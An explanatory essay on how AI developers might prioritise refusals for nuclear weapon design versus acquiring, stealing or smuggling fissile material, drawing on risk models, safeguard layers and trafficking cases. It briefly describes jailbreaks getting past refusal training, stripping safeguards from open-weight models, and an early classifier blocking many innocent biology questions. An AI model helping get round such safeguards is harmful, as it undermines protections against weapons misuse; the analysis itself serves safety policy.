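# AI refusals and help with acquiring, stealing or smuggling nuclear material

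## Nuclear material, AI safeguards and the question of what to refuse

Companies that build general-purpose AI models train them to decline certain requests, including requests for help with nuclear weapons. These requests may concern the physics and engineering of a weapon, or the nuclear material it needs, which a terrorist group would have to steal, buy or smuggle. Specialists in nuclear security, the work of keeping that material out of criminal hands, tend to worry more about the material than about the physics. If they are right, an AI developer with limited time might do better to guard against help with theft than against help with bomb design. Whether this holds depends on facts about uranium and plutonium, and on how AI companies block requests.

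### The material and who holds it

A nuclear explosive works by fission, in which the nucleus of an atom splits and releases energy and neutrons, and the neutrons split further nuclei. In a bomb this chain reaction has to grow extremely fast, and only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain it. The main ones are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, call fissile materials essential to every type of nuclear explosive, from the earliest fission bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons.

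Highly enriched uranium and plutonium have to be manufactured. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety (isotope) that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with gas centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less. At 20% the uranium counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers usually want more than 90%. The 20% threshold is partly a convention. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) cites studies showing that uranium enriched to more than 10% could make a practical weapon, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and most national regulators keep to 20%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

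All of this takes heavy industry. The US National Academies, in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), judged that building and running the necessary plants is "outside the reach of non-state actors". Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, told Canadian legislators in testimony published on openparliament.ca that more than 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, went into making the material rather than designing and building the bombs. Kristensen and Korda list significant enrichment plants in only 14 countries, and some of those plants may not be running. So a group that wants fissile material has to get it from somebody who has already made it.

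The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), estimated that the world had about 1,810 tonnes of fissile material at the start of 2025, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Russia and the United States own more than nine-tenths of the uranium, most of it in weapons or available for them. Most of the plutonium, some 430 tonnes, is not available for weapons. That includes about 117 tonnes that Britain declares as civilian, nearly 100 in France and 44 that belong to Japan, which stores most of its share abroad.

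Measuring stocks in tonnes can give a misleading picture of the risk of theft, because a thief needs only kilograms. The National Academies counted 22 countries with at least 1 kg of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and about 85 facilities still operating with highly enriched uranium, 56 of them in Russia. Another 32 countries, plus Taiwan, have removed all of their stocks.

"Safeguards" means one thing in the nuclear field and another in AI. Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping by which an outside body checks that a state is not diverting material to weapons. By the panel's figures, they cover only about 8 of the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The rest is still guarded. A warhead store, for example, has soldiers but no international inspectors.

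Still, Iran's case shows why accounting for nuclear material matters. The IAEA last estimated the country's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025, at 440.9 kg. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). This is a dispute with a government, not a theft, but if some of the material did go missing, outsiders might not find out.

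How strictly a state should guard nuclear material depends on the material's type and quantity. The IAEA recommends three categories, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces in *Appendix M to Part 110*. Category I material should get the strictest protection.

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
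| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

"Unirradiated" covers material that has never been in a reactor and material that has been in one but now gives off little radiation (at most 1 gray per hour at one metre, unshielded). Spent fuel recently removed from a reactor is far more radioactive and very dangerous to handle.

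The strictest protection starts at the Category I thresholds, which are well below the IAEA's rough measure of how much material one device takes. That measure is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium.

### Radioactive sources are something else

Radioactive sources are different from fissile material, though public discussion often confuses the two. Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, for example, and construction firms use them to inspect welds. A "dirty bomb" would scatter this material with ordinary explosives, but no quantity of it will produce a nuclear explosion. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* says a nuclear blast is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. The NRC expects that in most dirty bombs the explosive itself would harm people more than the radiation, and that the main damage would be panic, contaminated property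 and an expensive cleanup. Radioactive sources are also very common. The NRC and the US states that share its work administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive materials, and the NRC considers the vast majority of these materials useless for a dirty bomb.

Headlines about nuclear theft can confuse nuclear material with other radioactive material. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026), published in the trade newsletter in March 2026, stated that 55% of "nuclear thefts" had happened during transport. The figure came from an IAEA database that covers all types of radioactive material outside regulatory control. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), 14% of the 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 involved nuclear material, a class that includes ordinary uranium far too weak for a weapon. Another 60% involved other radioactive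 material, and the remaining 26% involved contaminated items and the like. If an AI developer based a filter for nuclear terrorism on these numbers, it would mostly target lost industrial and medical equipment.

### Design help and acquisition help

Design help is assistance with the physics and engineering of a nuclear device. For a non-state group that would mean a crude nuclear device, a simple explosive well short of a state's military weapon. Acquisition help is assistance with getting the material, and it comes in five kinds:

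- Target choice and theft planning: help in deciding which site or shipment to rob, and in working out how to do it.
- Insider recruitment: help in finding a person with authorised access to a site, its material or its information, and in persuading, deceiving or pressuring that person into misusing it.
- Deceptive procurement: help in getting material, or permission to hold it, from a legitimate supplier or regulator by lying about who the buyer is or what the material is for.
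- Contact with sellers: help in finding and dealing with someone who offers material illegally.
- Transport past detection: help in moving material across a border or through a checkpoint without anyone noticing it.

The list goes a little further than the specialist literature on AI does. Lackner and Kara (2025) drew on meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers for *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They divide an attack on a facility into choosing the target, planning the attack and carrying it out. Theft planning and insider recruitment fit that scheme easily. They also warn that AI could help an adversary pose as a trusted supplier to a nuclear site, which reverses deceptive procurement by making the criminal the seller. Their scheme ends with the attack, so it doesn't cover what happens to the material after it leaves the facility, or groups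 that look for a seller without ever going near one.

It is hard to say how much a group could gain from help in finding a seller. According to Physics Today, the IAEA does not know how many illegal sales have succeeded and finds it difficult to describe an "illicit nuclear market". Some people who offer nuclear material are swindlers with nothing radioactive to sell. If an AI model put a terrorist group in touch with one of them, everyone else would benefit, but developers should not count on that happening.

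Lackner and Kara give equal attention to sabotage, such as an attack on a power plant that releases radiation over the surrounding area. Sabotage is a separate danger because the attacker needs no fissile material and steals nothing, so a shortage of material doesn't prevent it.

Requests for help acquiring nuclear material are also harder to recognise by their subject matter than questions about bomb physics, because theft relies mostly on general skills. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up to work on safety, makes this point about the AI abilities that worry the forum's experts. It names three: piecing together scattered public information, planning complex attacks, and manipulating people and systems. These abilities would also be useful for attacking a dam or a bank, and for many honest purposes.

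### How a developer blocks a request

Developers have four main ways of keeping harmful help from a user, and they usually combine them. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, until it can also tell harmful from harmless requests that it has not seen before. This needs no extra system to run, but users can sometimes get round it with a "jailbreak", a way of wording the request that defeats the training.

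A classifier is a separate automated system that monitors a conversation and intervenes when it detects certain kinds of content. The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them is triggered, the user gets a reply from an older, less capable model rather than a refusal.

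*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) is the best public account of what it takes to build a classifier and how the classifier affects users. Anthropic wrote rules about what to allow and what to stop, produced training examples from those rules, then trained the classifier and tested it. Every classifier stops some harmless requests (false positives) and lets some harmful ones through (false negatives), and letting fewer harmful requests through usually means stopping more harmless ones. Anthropic at first chose to stop nearly all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely innocent. Two months later, after rewriting the rules in more detail, it cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests, so by its own later judgement most of what the first version stopped could have gone through.

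Refusal training and classifiers mostly act on a conversation as it happens. Developers can also review what a user has done over days or weeks and close an account that shows a pattern of misuse. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, in part to catch misuse spread across many separate requests. Account review could matter a good deal when users seek help acquiring nuclear material, because their purpose may become clear only from a series of questions.

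Verified access loosens the rules for people who can show who they are. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that the company offers to vetted organisations through verification programmes, because its cybersecurity and biology skills could be used for harm as well as good. Life scientists can apply for more permissive biology safeguards. A nuclear version would have to include plant security staff, regulators and customs officers, who need to ask about theft and smuggling as part of their work.

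A developer can use all of these layers only when it runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the download does not include the classifier, the account review or the identity checks. It does include the refusal training, but Lackner and Kara note that a malicious user can easily disable such safeguards. Leaving dangerous information out of the model's training might remain effective after the download. The Frontier Model Forum calls that measure promising but regards its effectiveness as an open question. The forum also points out that the nuclear industry could publish less about its sites, which would keep the information out of every model at once but reduce public openness.

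### Which requests come first

A good classifier takes expert time to define, build and test, and few nuclear experts also understand AI. Refusals also turn away legitimate users, since most people who ask about enriched uranium or border detectors are students, journalists, engineers or officials with a decent reason. A developer can refuse both design help and acquisition help while giving one priority. That priority determines where the experts spend their months, which kind of request gets its own classifier, and how many false positives the company will accept to block those requests.

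The Frontier Model Forum reports substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and who should take them. Developers have limited attention, and every refusal has some downside, so the question is whether they should guard first against requests for help with building a bomb or requests for help with getting the nuclear material for it. If the latter, they also need to decide which of the five kinds should come first.

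## The reasoning from scarce material to refusal priorities

The case for guarding first against acquisition help has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fissile material is the binding barrier for a terrorist group that wants a nuclear weapon. In other words, it is the obstacle that most limits the group's chance of success, so that easing the others changes little.
2. Enough design information is already public that an AI model could add little to it.
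3. An AI model could make fissile material easier to acquire.
4. A refusal can withhold that help.
5. Therefore developers should put acquisition help first.

Specialists on nuclear terrorism were debating the premises about material and design information long before language models could plan. That literature can't settle the AI premises about what a model can make easier and what a refusal can withhold, but it describes the obstacles in enough detail to give some idea of which ones more information would remove.

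### What remains to do once a group has the material

Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, defend both nuclear premises. They think getting the material is the hardest part of making a bomb, and they see few grounds for confidence that a highly capable group would fail once it had enough. Like Bunn's figure for the Manhattan Project, the US Defense Department estimate they cite attributes 90% of the difficulty to producing the material. Both figures describe a state's task, though. A thief skips production, so the 90% measures the work a theft would save, not how hard the theft would be.

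Iraq spent billions of dollars without getting a bomb, and sceptics have often asked how a small group could do better. Bunn and Wier answer that Iraq spent the money on producing material, and that a state wants a safe, reliable weapon that a missile or an aircraft can carry, while terrorists might settle for one crude device. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, cites the CIA's view that stolen or purchased material would have cut the time Iraq needed from years to months.

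In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller takes the other side, arguing that governments have greatly exaggerated the nuclear danger. He cites several experts. Five scientists at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, wrote that drawings of the general principles are easy to find but that detailed drawings and specifications are not. They thought a group would also need experts in several fields and many months of experiments to build a bomb. The physicists Wirz and Egger concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Mueller also notes that North Korea's 2006 test fizzled after decades of investment.

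As a counterexample, Allison describes how Senator Joe Biden asked the three main US weapons laboratories whether they could make a crude device if they had the material. All three said yes, and they then built one from parts on open sale. But these laboratories employ some of the most experienced bomb designers in the world. Their success shows that a group wouldn't need special parts, but it doesn't show that a group without such expertise could build a device.

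Michael Levi, whose book *On Nuclear Terrorism* came out in 2007, falls somewhere between the two camps. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, he told an audience that "design is not the hard part" and that owning a car manual doesn't mean you can build a car in your garage.

The car manual is a problem for the premise about design information. Unlike a manual, an AI model can answer follow-up questions, and it may notice a user's mistakes. If terrorist groups mainly lack skill, this might help them a good deal even if all the information were already public. Bunn and Wier themselves report that neither al-Qaeda nor Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, appeared to have put together the capabilities to make a bomb. These were the two best-financed groups to have tried, and both could read the open literature. Defenders of the argument therefore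 have to show both that the information is public and that a model would add little skill.

### Bunn's numbers

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, estimates the whole sequence from the first attempt to the explosion. A group that makes an attempt picks one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft with an insider, purchase on a black market, or a gift from a state. For each route Bunn multiplies the chance that the group picks it by the chance that it works, and he adds up the results to get the overall chance of acquisition:

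(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.20

He then multiplies this by the chance that the group can turn the material into a working bomb (0.4) and the chance that it can deliver and detonate the bomb (0.7):

0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

About one attempt in 18 therefore ends in a nuclear explosion. If two groups in the world each have a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, the risk of an explosion is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn offered these values as one plausible set and invited readers who disagreed to substitute their own.

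Bunn (2020) ran the model again with a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs in an MIT lecture, *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*. The last two rows of the table follow from Bunn's figures. No probability can exceed 1, so a chance of 0.2, for example, can rise at most fivefold.

| | 2006 example | 2020, pessimistic | 2020, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt gets material | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
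| Chance of then making a working bomb | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of then delivering and detonating it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance of an attack within ten years | 29% | 27% | 0.78% |
| Most that the chance of acquisition could rise | 5 times | 5.3 times | 10.3 times |
| Most that the chance of making a bomb could rise | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |

By these numbers, acquiring material is not much more of an obstacle than making and delivering the bomb. In the 2006 example, the chance of acquiring material is 0.20, and the combined chance of making and delivering the bomb is 0.28. In the optimistic set, making and delivering the bomb is less likely than acquiring the material, at 0.08 compared with 0.10. Easing the other obstacles would also make a substantial difference. Bunn notes that an attempt's chance of success is proportional to each of the main factors, so doubling any one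 of them doubles that chance.

Bunn wants governments to put so much effort into guarding the material because that is where they have the most leverage. They know where it is until someone steals it, and after that it could be anywhere. In one of his calculations, better security halves the chance that either kind of theft succeeds, which also makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed and attempts 20% less common. The ten-year risk falls from 29% to 14%. An AI company can only withhold its model's help, so a ranking of defences that makes sense for governments doesn't necessarily make sense for refusals.

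The table gives the argument some support, because acquisition has about twice as much room to rise as bomb-making in all three columns. How much a model could raise the chance of acquisition depends on the route. In the 2006 example, doubling the success of insider theft would raise it from 0.20 to 0.29, while doubling the success of black-market purchases would raise it to 0.26. These may be underestimates, since Bunn expects groups to choose whichever method they think most likely to work. If insider theft succeeded 60% of the time and every group switched to it, the chance of acquisition would triple. Bunn has no separate route for lying to a legitimate supplier or regulator, so none of these figures covers deceptive procurement.

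### Longer chains of obstacles

Levi divides the plot into more stages. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's book, explains its central idea that terrorists have to succeed at every stage, so the defence only has to stop them at one. If a plot has ten stages and the group has an 80% chance at each, it will complete all ten only about 10% of the time. Levi therefore wants several imperfect defences working together, though he too puts security at the stockpiles first.

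Levi suspects that odds like these could deter a group from trying. Many terrorist organisations avoid operations that are likely to fail, even when their members are willing to die. He cites US estimates that only 35% to 70% of the cocaine leaving South America for the United States arrives. A drug smuggler can tolerate such losses, but a group with a single load of uranium may not want to risk them. Allison draws the opposite lesson from the cocaine trade, calculating that the authorities seize only about 13% of what passes through Mexico.

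Levi's arithmetic also applies when an AI model improves the plotters' chances. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raised each of those ten chances from 80% to 90%. The chance of completing all ten stages would rise from about 11% to 35%. If the model instead made one stage certain and didn't affect the other nine, the chance would rise only to 13%. So an assistant that helps a little with every stage could be more dangerous than one that gives expert help with a single stage. This is a problem for any refusal priority based on subject matter, because no single request in such a plot has to look important.

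Mueller extends the multiplication to 20 barriers, from finding a badly secured source of highly enriched uranium to setting off a working bomb. With a 50% chance at each barrier, which he considers absurdly generous, a group would succeed once in 1,048,576 attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would succeed once in about 3.5 billion. Even at the 50% odds, a hundred attempts would have less than one chance in 10,000 of producing a single success.

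About seven of the 20 barriers concern getting the material and taking it out of the country, eight concern building the bomb in secret, and five concern delivery and detonation. By Mueller's count, only one or two are the technical work of making the device, and much of the building stage is about recruiting people, keeping them loyal and avoiding notice. If a group has a 50% chance of passing each barrier, design help that removed two would quadruple its chances of success, while acquisition help that removed seven would multiply them by 128. The list, by a leading sceptic of nuclear terrorism, thus seems to support guarding acquisition, but the result depends on how finely he divided each stage. He admits that several entries could count as two or three, and an engineer could probably split the technical work into ten.

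Allison replies that Mueller's approach "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment". A group would finish some of the steps before it went after any material, so by then the chance of completing those steps would be 100%. Allison considers other steps unnecessary, such as placing a technically skilled team in the target country beforehand. Mueller also assumes that the police would be hunting for the missing uranium, but in none of the 18 documented cases that Allison mentions had anyone reported the seized material missing. The point about early steps holds only for a group that is ready to go after material, because a group that is just starting out still has to complete them.

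A bigger problem is that multiplying 20 average chances gives the right answer only if the barriers are independent, so that groups that pass one are no more or less likely than other groups to pass the next. Mueller tried to make them independent. He concedes that some links remain but doubts that they matter, because odds a thousand times better than one in 3.5 billion would still be one in 3.5 million.

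The links could matter a great deal. Suppose that half of all groups are competent and pass each barrier 90% of the time, while the other half are incompetent and pass each one 10% of the time. The average chance at every barrier is 50%, as in Mueller's generous calculation. But a competent group gets through all 20 about 12% of the time, so roughly 6% of all attempts succeed, instead of one in a million. Nobody knows whether any group is that good, but the total risk depends far more on the best groups than on the average one.

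Bunn gives another reason in the 2020 lecture, where one of the slides reads, "In security, failures are not independent." Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, seek out the site least able to withstand them and plan for the main and backup systems to fail together.

This heated dispute matters less to an AI developer than it might seem. If nuclear terrorism is extremely unlikely, developers should put less effort into nuclear refusals of every kind. But the risk of helping with acquisition relative to helping with design stays the same, because a lower overall risk reduces both by the same proportion.

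### An example with two factors

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a group has a 0.001 chance of acquiring enough material and, if it gets the material, a 0.3 chance of building and delivering a bomb. Its chance of success is:

0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

Out of 10,000 such attempts, 10 get the material and 3 end in an explosion. If AI doubled the chance of acquiring the material, 20 would get it and 6 would end in an explosion. If AI instead doubled the chance of building and delivering a weapon, 10 would still get the material, but 6 would end in an explosion. Acquiring the material is 300 times less likely than building and delivering a weapon once one has it. Doubling either chance has the same effect on the number of explosions, so a step's low probability does not by itself make it the better target for refusals.

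Lack of material is a binding barrier for the 9,990 attempts that never get any, so design help achieves nothing there. But a developer can't tell in advance whether a request comes from one of the other 10, where design help could be disastrous.

The two factors differ in how far they can rise. The chance of building and delivering a weapon can rise from 0.3 to at most 1, an increase of about 3.3 times. Design help alone couldn't achieve even that, because the 0.3 includes the chance of delivery. If the chance of building were 0.5 and the chance of delivery 0.6, flawless design help would only double the total. The chance of acquisition could in principle rise a thousandfold, but AI help might not raise it that far, because the obstacle that keeps it so low might be a physical barrier such as a steel door.

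So the priority also depends on how far a model's information would move each factor, and on how much of that help a refusal would remove. As a first approximation, take the percentage by which AI would raise a factor and multiply it by the share of that rise that refusals would prevent. The result is the risk that refusals avert, as a percentage of the risk without AI. Here are two invented cases:

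| Case | Kind of help | Rise from AI | Share that refusals prevent | Risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition depends mostly on force | Acquisition | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| | Design | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Acquisition depends mostly on words | Acquisition | 200% | 20% | 40% |
| | Design | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The developer should guard against design help first if acquiring the material depends mostly on force, however scarce the material is. If acquisition depends mostly on what people say or write, the developer should guard against acquisition help first, even though refusals stop only a fifth of it because the requests look like ordinary ones. Scarcity can also be a reason to rank nuclear risk lower, and OpenAI has used the material barrier this way.

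The calculation leaves out a group's own estimate of its chances, which could favour either side. Bunn thinks this estimate strongly affects whether the group makes an attempt. A model that made a plot seem feasible could increase the number of attempts, even if its advice were poor. A refusal would avoid that too, whichever part of the plot the user asked about.

### Can information get past guards and locks?

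The premise that AI can ease acquisition may be wrong because much of what protects fissile material is physical. In Bunn's account, outsiders have a significant chance of stealing material only where their capability could exceed the site's security. That capability includes people, weapons and a plan, and a language model can offer only the plan. Outsiders can also learn very little about how a site guards against its own staff, and a model trained on public text has the same difficulty. Nor does advice remove the obstacle of price, which Levi considers a major barrier for all but the wealthiest terrorist organisations.

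On the other hand, one possible reason Bunn gives for why terrorists haven't tried to seize material by force is that they don't know which sites hold weapons-usable material or how those sites protect it. AI could help them find out by piecing together scattered public information, which is one of the abilities that worry the Frontier Model Forum's experts.

Physical protection also depends on people, because locks are much less of an obstacle when someone with a key helps the thief. Potter credits Levi with recognising that the main limits of physical protection are human, such as a weak security culture or leaders who won't pay for improvements. The 2020 lecture adds that insiders took part in the known thefts of highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

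Recruiting that person takes more than a persuasive message, though. Mueller points out that every insider would have to stay loyal through a long period of planning, with no leaks. Trust is also a problem on the black market, where Bunn thinks buyers and sellers have great difficulty connecting because each has to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent. An AI model can't show a buyer that a stranger is trustworthy, and if it encouraged more people to look for sellers, some of them might end up contacting undercover police.

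The physical objection therefore gives developers more reason to distinguish between kinds of acquisition help than to stop guarding against it altogether. A language model could plausibly help with choosing a target, which depends heavily on information, and with deceptive procurement, which consists largely of convincing documents and conversations. Insider recruitment and contact with sellers also involve a lot of communication, but they require trust, which takes time and usually a real person. A model would probably help least with an armed raid. A developer that puts acquisition help first among its refusal priorities should probably still give the five kinds different weights.

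### Skill and material are connected

The chance of acquisition and the chance of building a bomb are linked, though the two-factor example treats them as separate. Bunn says in the 2020 lecture that the usefulness of stolen material depends on its quantity, its quality and the capabilities of the group that has it. A more skilled group could use material that a less skilled one could not. Design help could therefore also make acquisition easier, by increasing the number of thefts or purchases worth attempting. If such help raised the chance of building a bomb by 50% and the chance of finding usable material by 20% (again, invented numbers), the total risk would rise by 80% rather than 50%.

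Acquisition help that kept a theft or a false purchase secret would also improve a group's chances of building the bomb, because the group would have more time to work and fewer people looking for it. Mueller's low odds for the building stage partly reflect the international manhunt he expects after a theft, and Bunn notes that an open assault would probably provoke such a response. Design help and acquisition help can each raise the odds of both getting the material and building the bomb, so the overlap doesn't clearly make either one the higher priority for refusal. It does mean that a developer shouldn't neglect design help on the grounds that terrorists have no material.

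### States need different help

The argument assumes an actor that cannot make its own nuclear material, but a government with enough money and time can. Its hardest task is building and running enrichment or reprocessing plants, so it would want an AI model's help with those plants and their specialised equipment. By the Defense Department's estimate, such help would bear on nine-tenths of the difficulty of making a weapon. It is separate from weapon design and from stealing, buying or smuggling material, so a developer that concentrated on refusing help with theft and smuggling would miss it.

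A state may also lie to suppliers, but usually to obtain equipment for making material. It has little reason to recruit an insider at a foreign vault. It is also unlikely to give material to terrorists. In his 2006 example, Bunn gives a group that asks a state for material only a 5% chance of success, because the state would risk overwhelming retaliation if investigators traced the material back to it.

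Refusals are probably less of an obstacle to a government than to a small group. A government can train its own specialists over many years, and it can run an open-weight model on its own computers with the safeguards removed. But governments have built nuclear weapons and terrorists have not, so saving a government even a little time could be significant. A developer that worried mainly about governments would restrict detailed help with enrichment and reprocessing before help with theft. It would also recognise the requests more easily, because questions about running an enrichment plant use specialised vocabulary.

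## What recorded thefts, seizures and undercover purchases show

Thieves have taken fissile material from laboratories and naval stores, and sellers have carried it across borders to look for buyers. Police, journalists and researchers have described a few dozen of these cases. These accounts show what stopped the offenders, which gives some idea of whether better information would have helped them.

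### The IAEA's count

The largest collection is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, with its 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. The agency sorts them by what the people involved seem to have intended, and Nuclear Engineering International gives the latest figures:

| Group | Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 359 |
| II | Unknown | 1,120 |
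| III | Absent or unlikely | 3,147 |

A common Group III incident is an old radioactive source turning up in scrap metal. Group I includes real trafficking as well as scams and frauds, which made up almost 13% of the group's incidents up to the end of 2023, according to the IAEA (2024).

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are rare in all three groups. Up to 2023, the IAEA counted 16 incidents involving these materials in Group I, two in Group II and 23 in Group III, or about 1% of the 4,243 incidents on file. These counts exclude smoke detectors, neutron sources and other devices that contain a little plutonium. Some of the 23 Group III incidents were shipments of scrap metal contaminated with highly enriched uranium. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved only grams. The last to involve kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today.

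The database lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts, but up to 2023 the IAEA had confirmed a link to trafficking in only 4% of thefts and could not determine the intent in about 87%. Most of the stolen or lost material is industrial and medical radioactive sources. One motive for stealing them is that the devices look valuable as scrap or for resale, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

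Reporting is also voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. They reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of earlier incidents. The public can see the totals but not the individual entries, so evidence about what offenders found difficult has to come from court records, journalists and researchers.

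### Seven cases

| Date and place | Material | Probable source | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | Luch institute, Podolsk | Police arrested the thief over other thefts |
| 1994, Prague | 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium | Research institute in Obninsk, Russia | Anonymous tip |
| 2003, Georgian border | About 180 g of highly enriched uranium | Unknown | Arrest at the border |
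| 2006, Tbilisi, Georgia | 79.5 g of highly enriched uranium | Unknown | Undercover operation |
| 2010, Tbilisi, Georgia | 18 g of highly enriched uranium | The man arrested in 2003 | Undercover operation |
| 2011, Chisinau, Moldova | A sample of highly enriched uranium | Russian military site | Police operation |
| 2022, Thailand | Traces of plutonium in samples of uranium and thorium | Myanmar, according to the sellers | Undercover operation |

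The Luch thief, Leonid Smirnov, was a chemical engineer who had worked at the institute for more than 25 years. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes his job as weighing, recording and handing out highly enriched uranium. He was worried about money, and according to PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, he began plotting after he came across a newspaper article about another uranium thief. He took the material over five months. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2002, police arrested him in October 1992 on suspicion of stealing equipment and found the uranium only afterwards. Smirnov had no buyer in mind and was trying to find out whether there was a market. A Russian court gave him three years' probation.

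The group in Prague brought its uranium into the country by train and spent about six months trying to sell it, until an anonymous caller told the police which parked car it was in. One member had worked at a Russian nuclear institute. In June 1995 the Czech authorities recovered two more small amounts that seemed to come from the same source. GAO's case histories also link these amounts to uranium that German police had seized in Landshut in June 1994.

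Two of the three Georgian seizures involve the same man. In 2002 an Armenian named Garik Dadayan brought a packet of powder to Hrant Ohanyan, an acquaintance at the Yerevan Physics Institute, and asked whether it was weapons-grade and would make him rich. Ohanyan could confirm that it was uranium but could not judge its enrichment or price, the Taipei Times (2010) reported. Georgian officers arrested Dadayan at the border the next year. He served only a few months of an Armenian prison sentence, according to The Moscow Times (2010). In 2010 Ohanyan and a partner went to Tbilisi to sell a sample they said came from Dadayan, and found that their buyer was an undercover officer. *Nuclear Smuggling in Georgia Highlights Need for Stronger Safeguards* (Gard and DeNardi, 2010) describes Ohanyan as a failed businessman and his partner as the physicist, so even basic facts about a case that went to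 court can be uncertain.

In the 2006 seizure, Georgian officers and the CIA caught a Russian named Oleg Khinsagov with uranium. News reports put the quantity at 100 g, but the Georgian government later told the IAEA that it was 79.5 g, enriched to 89%. Neither side looks very competent in Bronner's *100 Grams (and Counting...)*, which describes Khinsagov carrying the uranium in his pocket and the investigators arriving at the climax of their operation without any cash.

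In Moldova, a former policeman brought the uranium sample to Chisinau in a shopping bag, and three other people handled it on its way to a prospective buyer. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that this uranium and the material in two earlier cases, spread over more than a decade, appeared to have come from the same restricted military installation in Russia.

The most recent case is the US prosecution of Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors describe as a leader in the yakuza, Japan's organised crime syndicates. He offered nuclear material to an undercover agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, according to the agency's press release *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026). The agent introduced him to another participant in the operation, who posed as an Iranian general. In return for the material, Ebisawa and his associates wanted weapons for an insurgent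 group in Myanmar. One of them claimed that the group had more than 2,000 kg of thorium and more than 100 kg of uranium, and could produce as much as five tons of nuclear material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Japanese Yakuza Leader Pleads Guilty to Nuclear Materials Trafficking*. The uranium on offer was yellowcake, an ore concentrate that cannot be used in a bomb without enrichment.

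The samples did contain some weapons-grade plutonium, but that term describes the mix of isotopes rather than the quantity. *The Nuclear Materials in the Ebisawa Indictment*, a 2024 post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, put the amount at milligrams at most and suggested that the barrels in Ebisawa's photographs were probably empty. The plutonium's origin is also puzzling because, as the Lowy Institute's *Myanmar's impossible plutonium puzzle* points out, Myanmar has never had the facilities to make a nuclear weapon. Ebisawa's crime was serious, with a 20-year sentence, but the case provides almost no evidence that anyone had enough plutonium to sell.

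### Insiders who recruited themselves

*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists 18 cases involving fissile material from the former Soviet Union between 1991 and 2001. Facility workers or naval personnel took part in at least five, or six if the former nuclear worker in the Prague group is counted. In most of the others, nobody has publicly established who took the material. None of the entries describes an armed raid.

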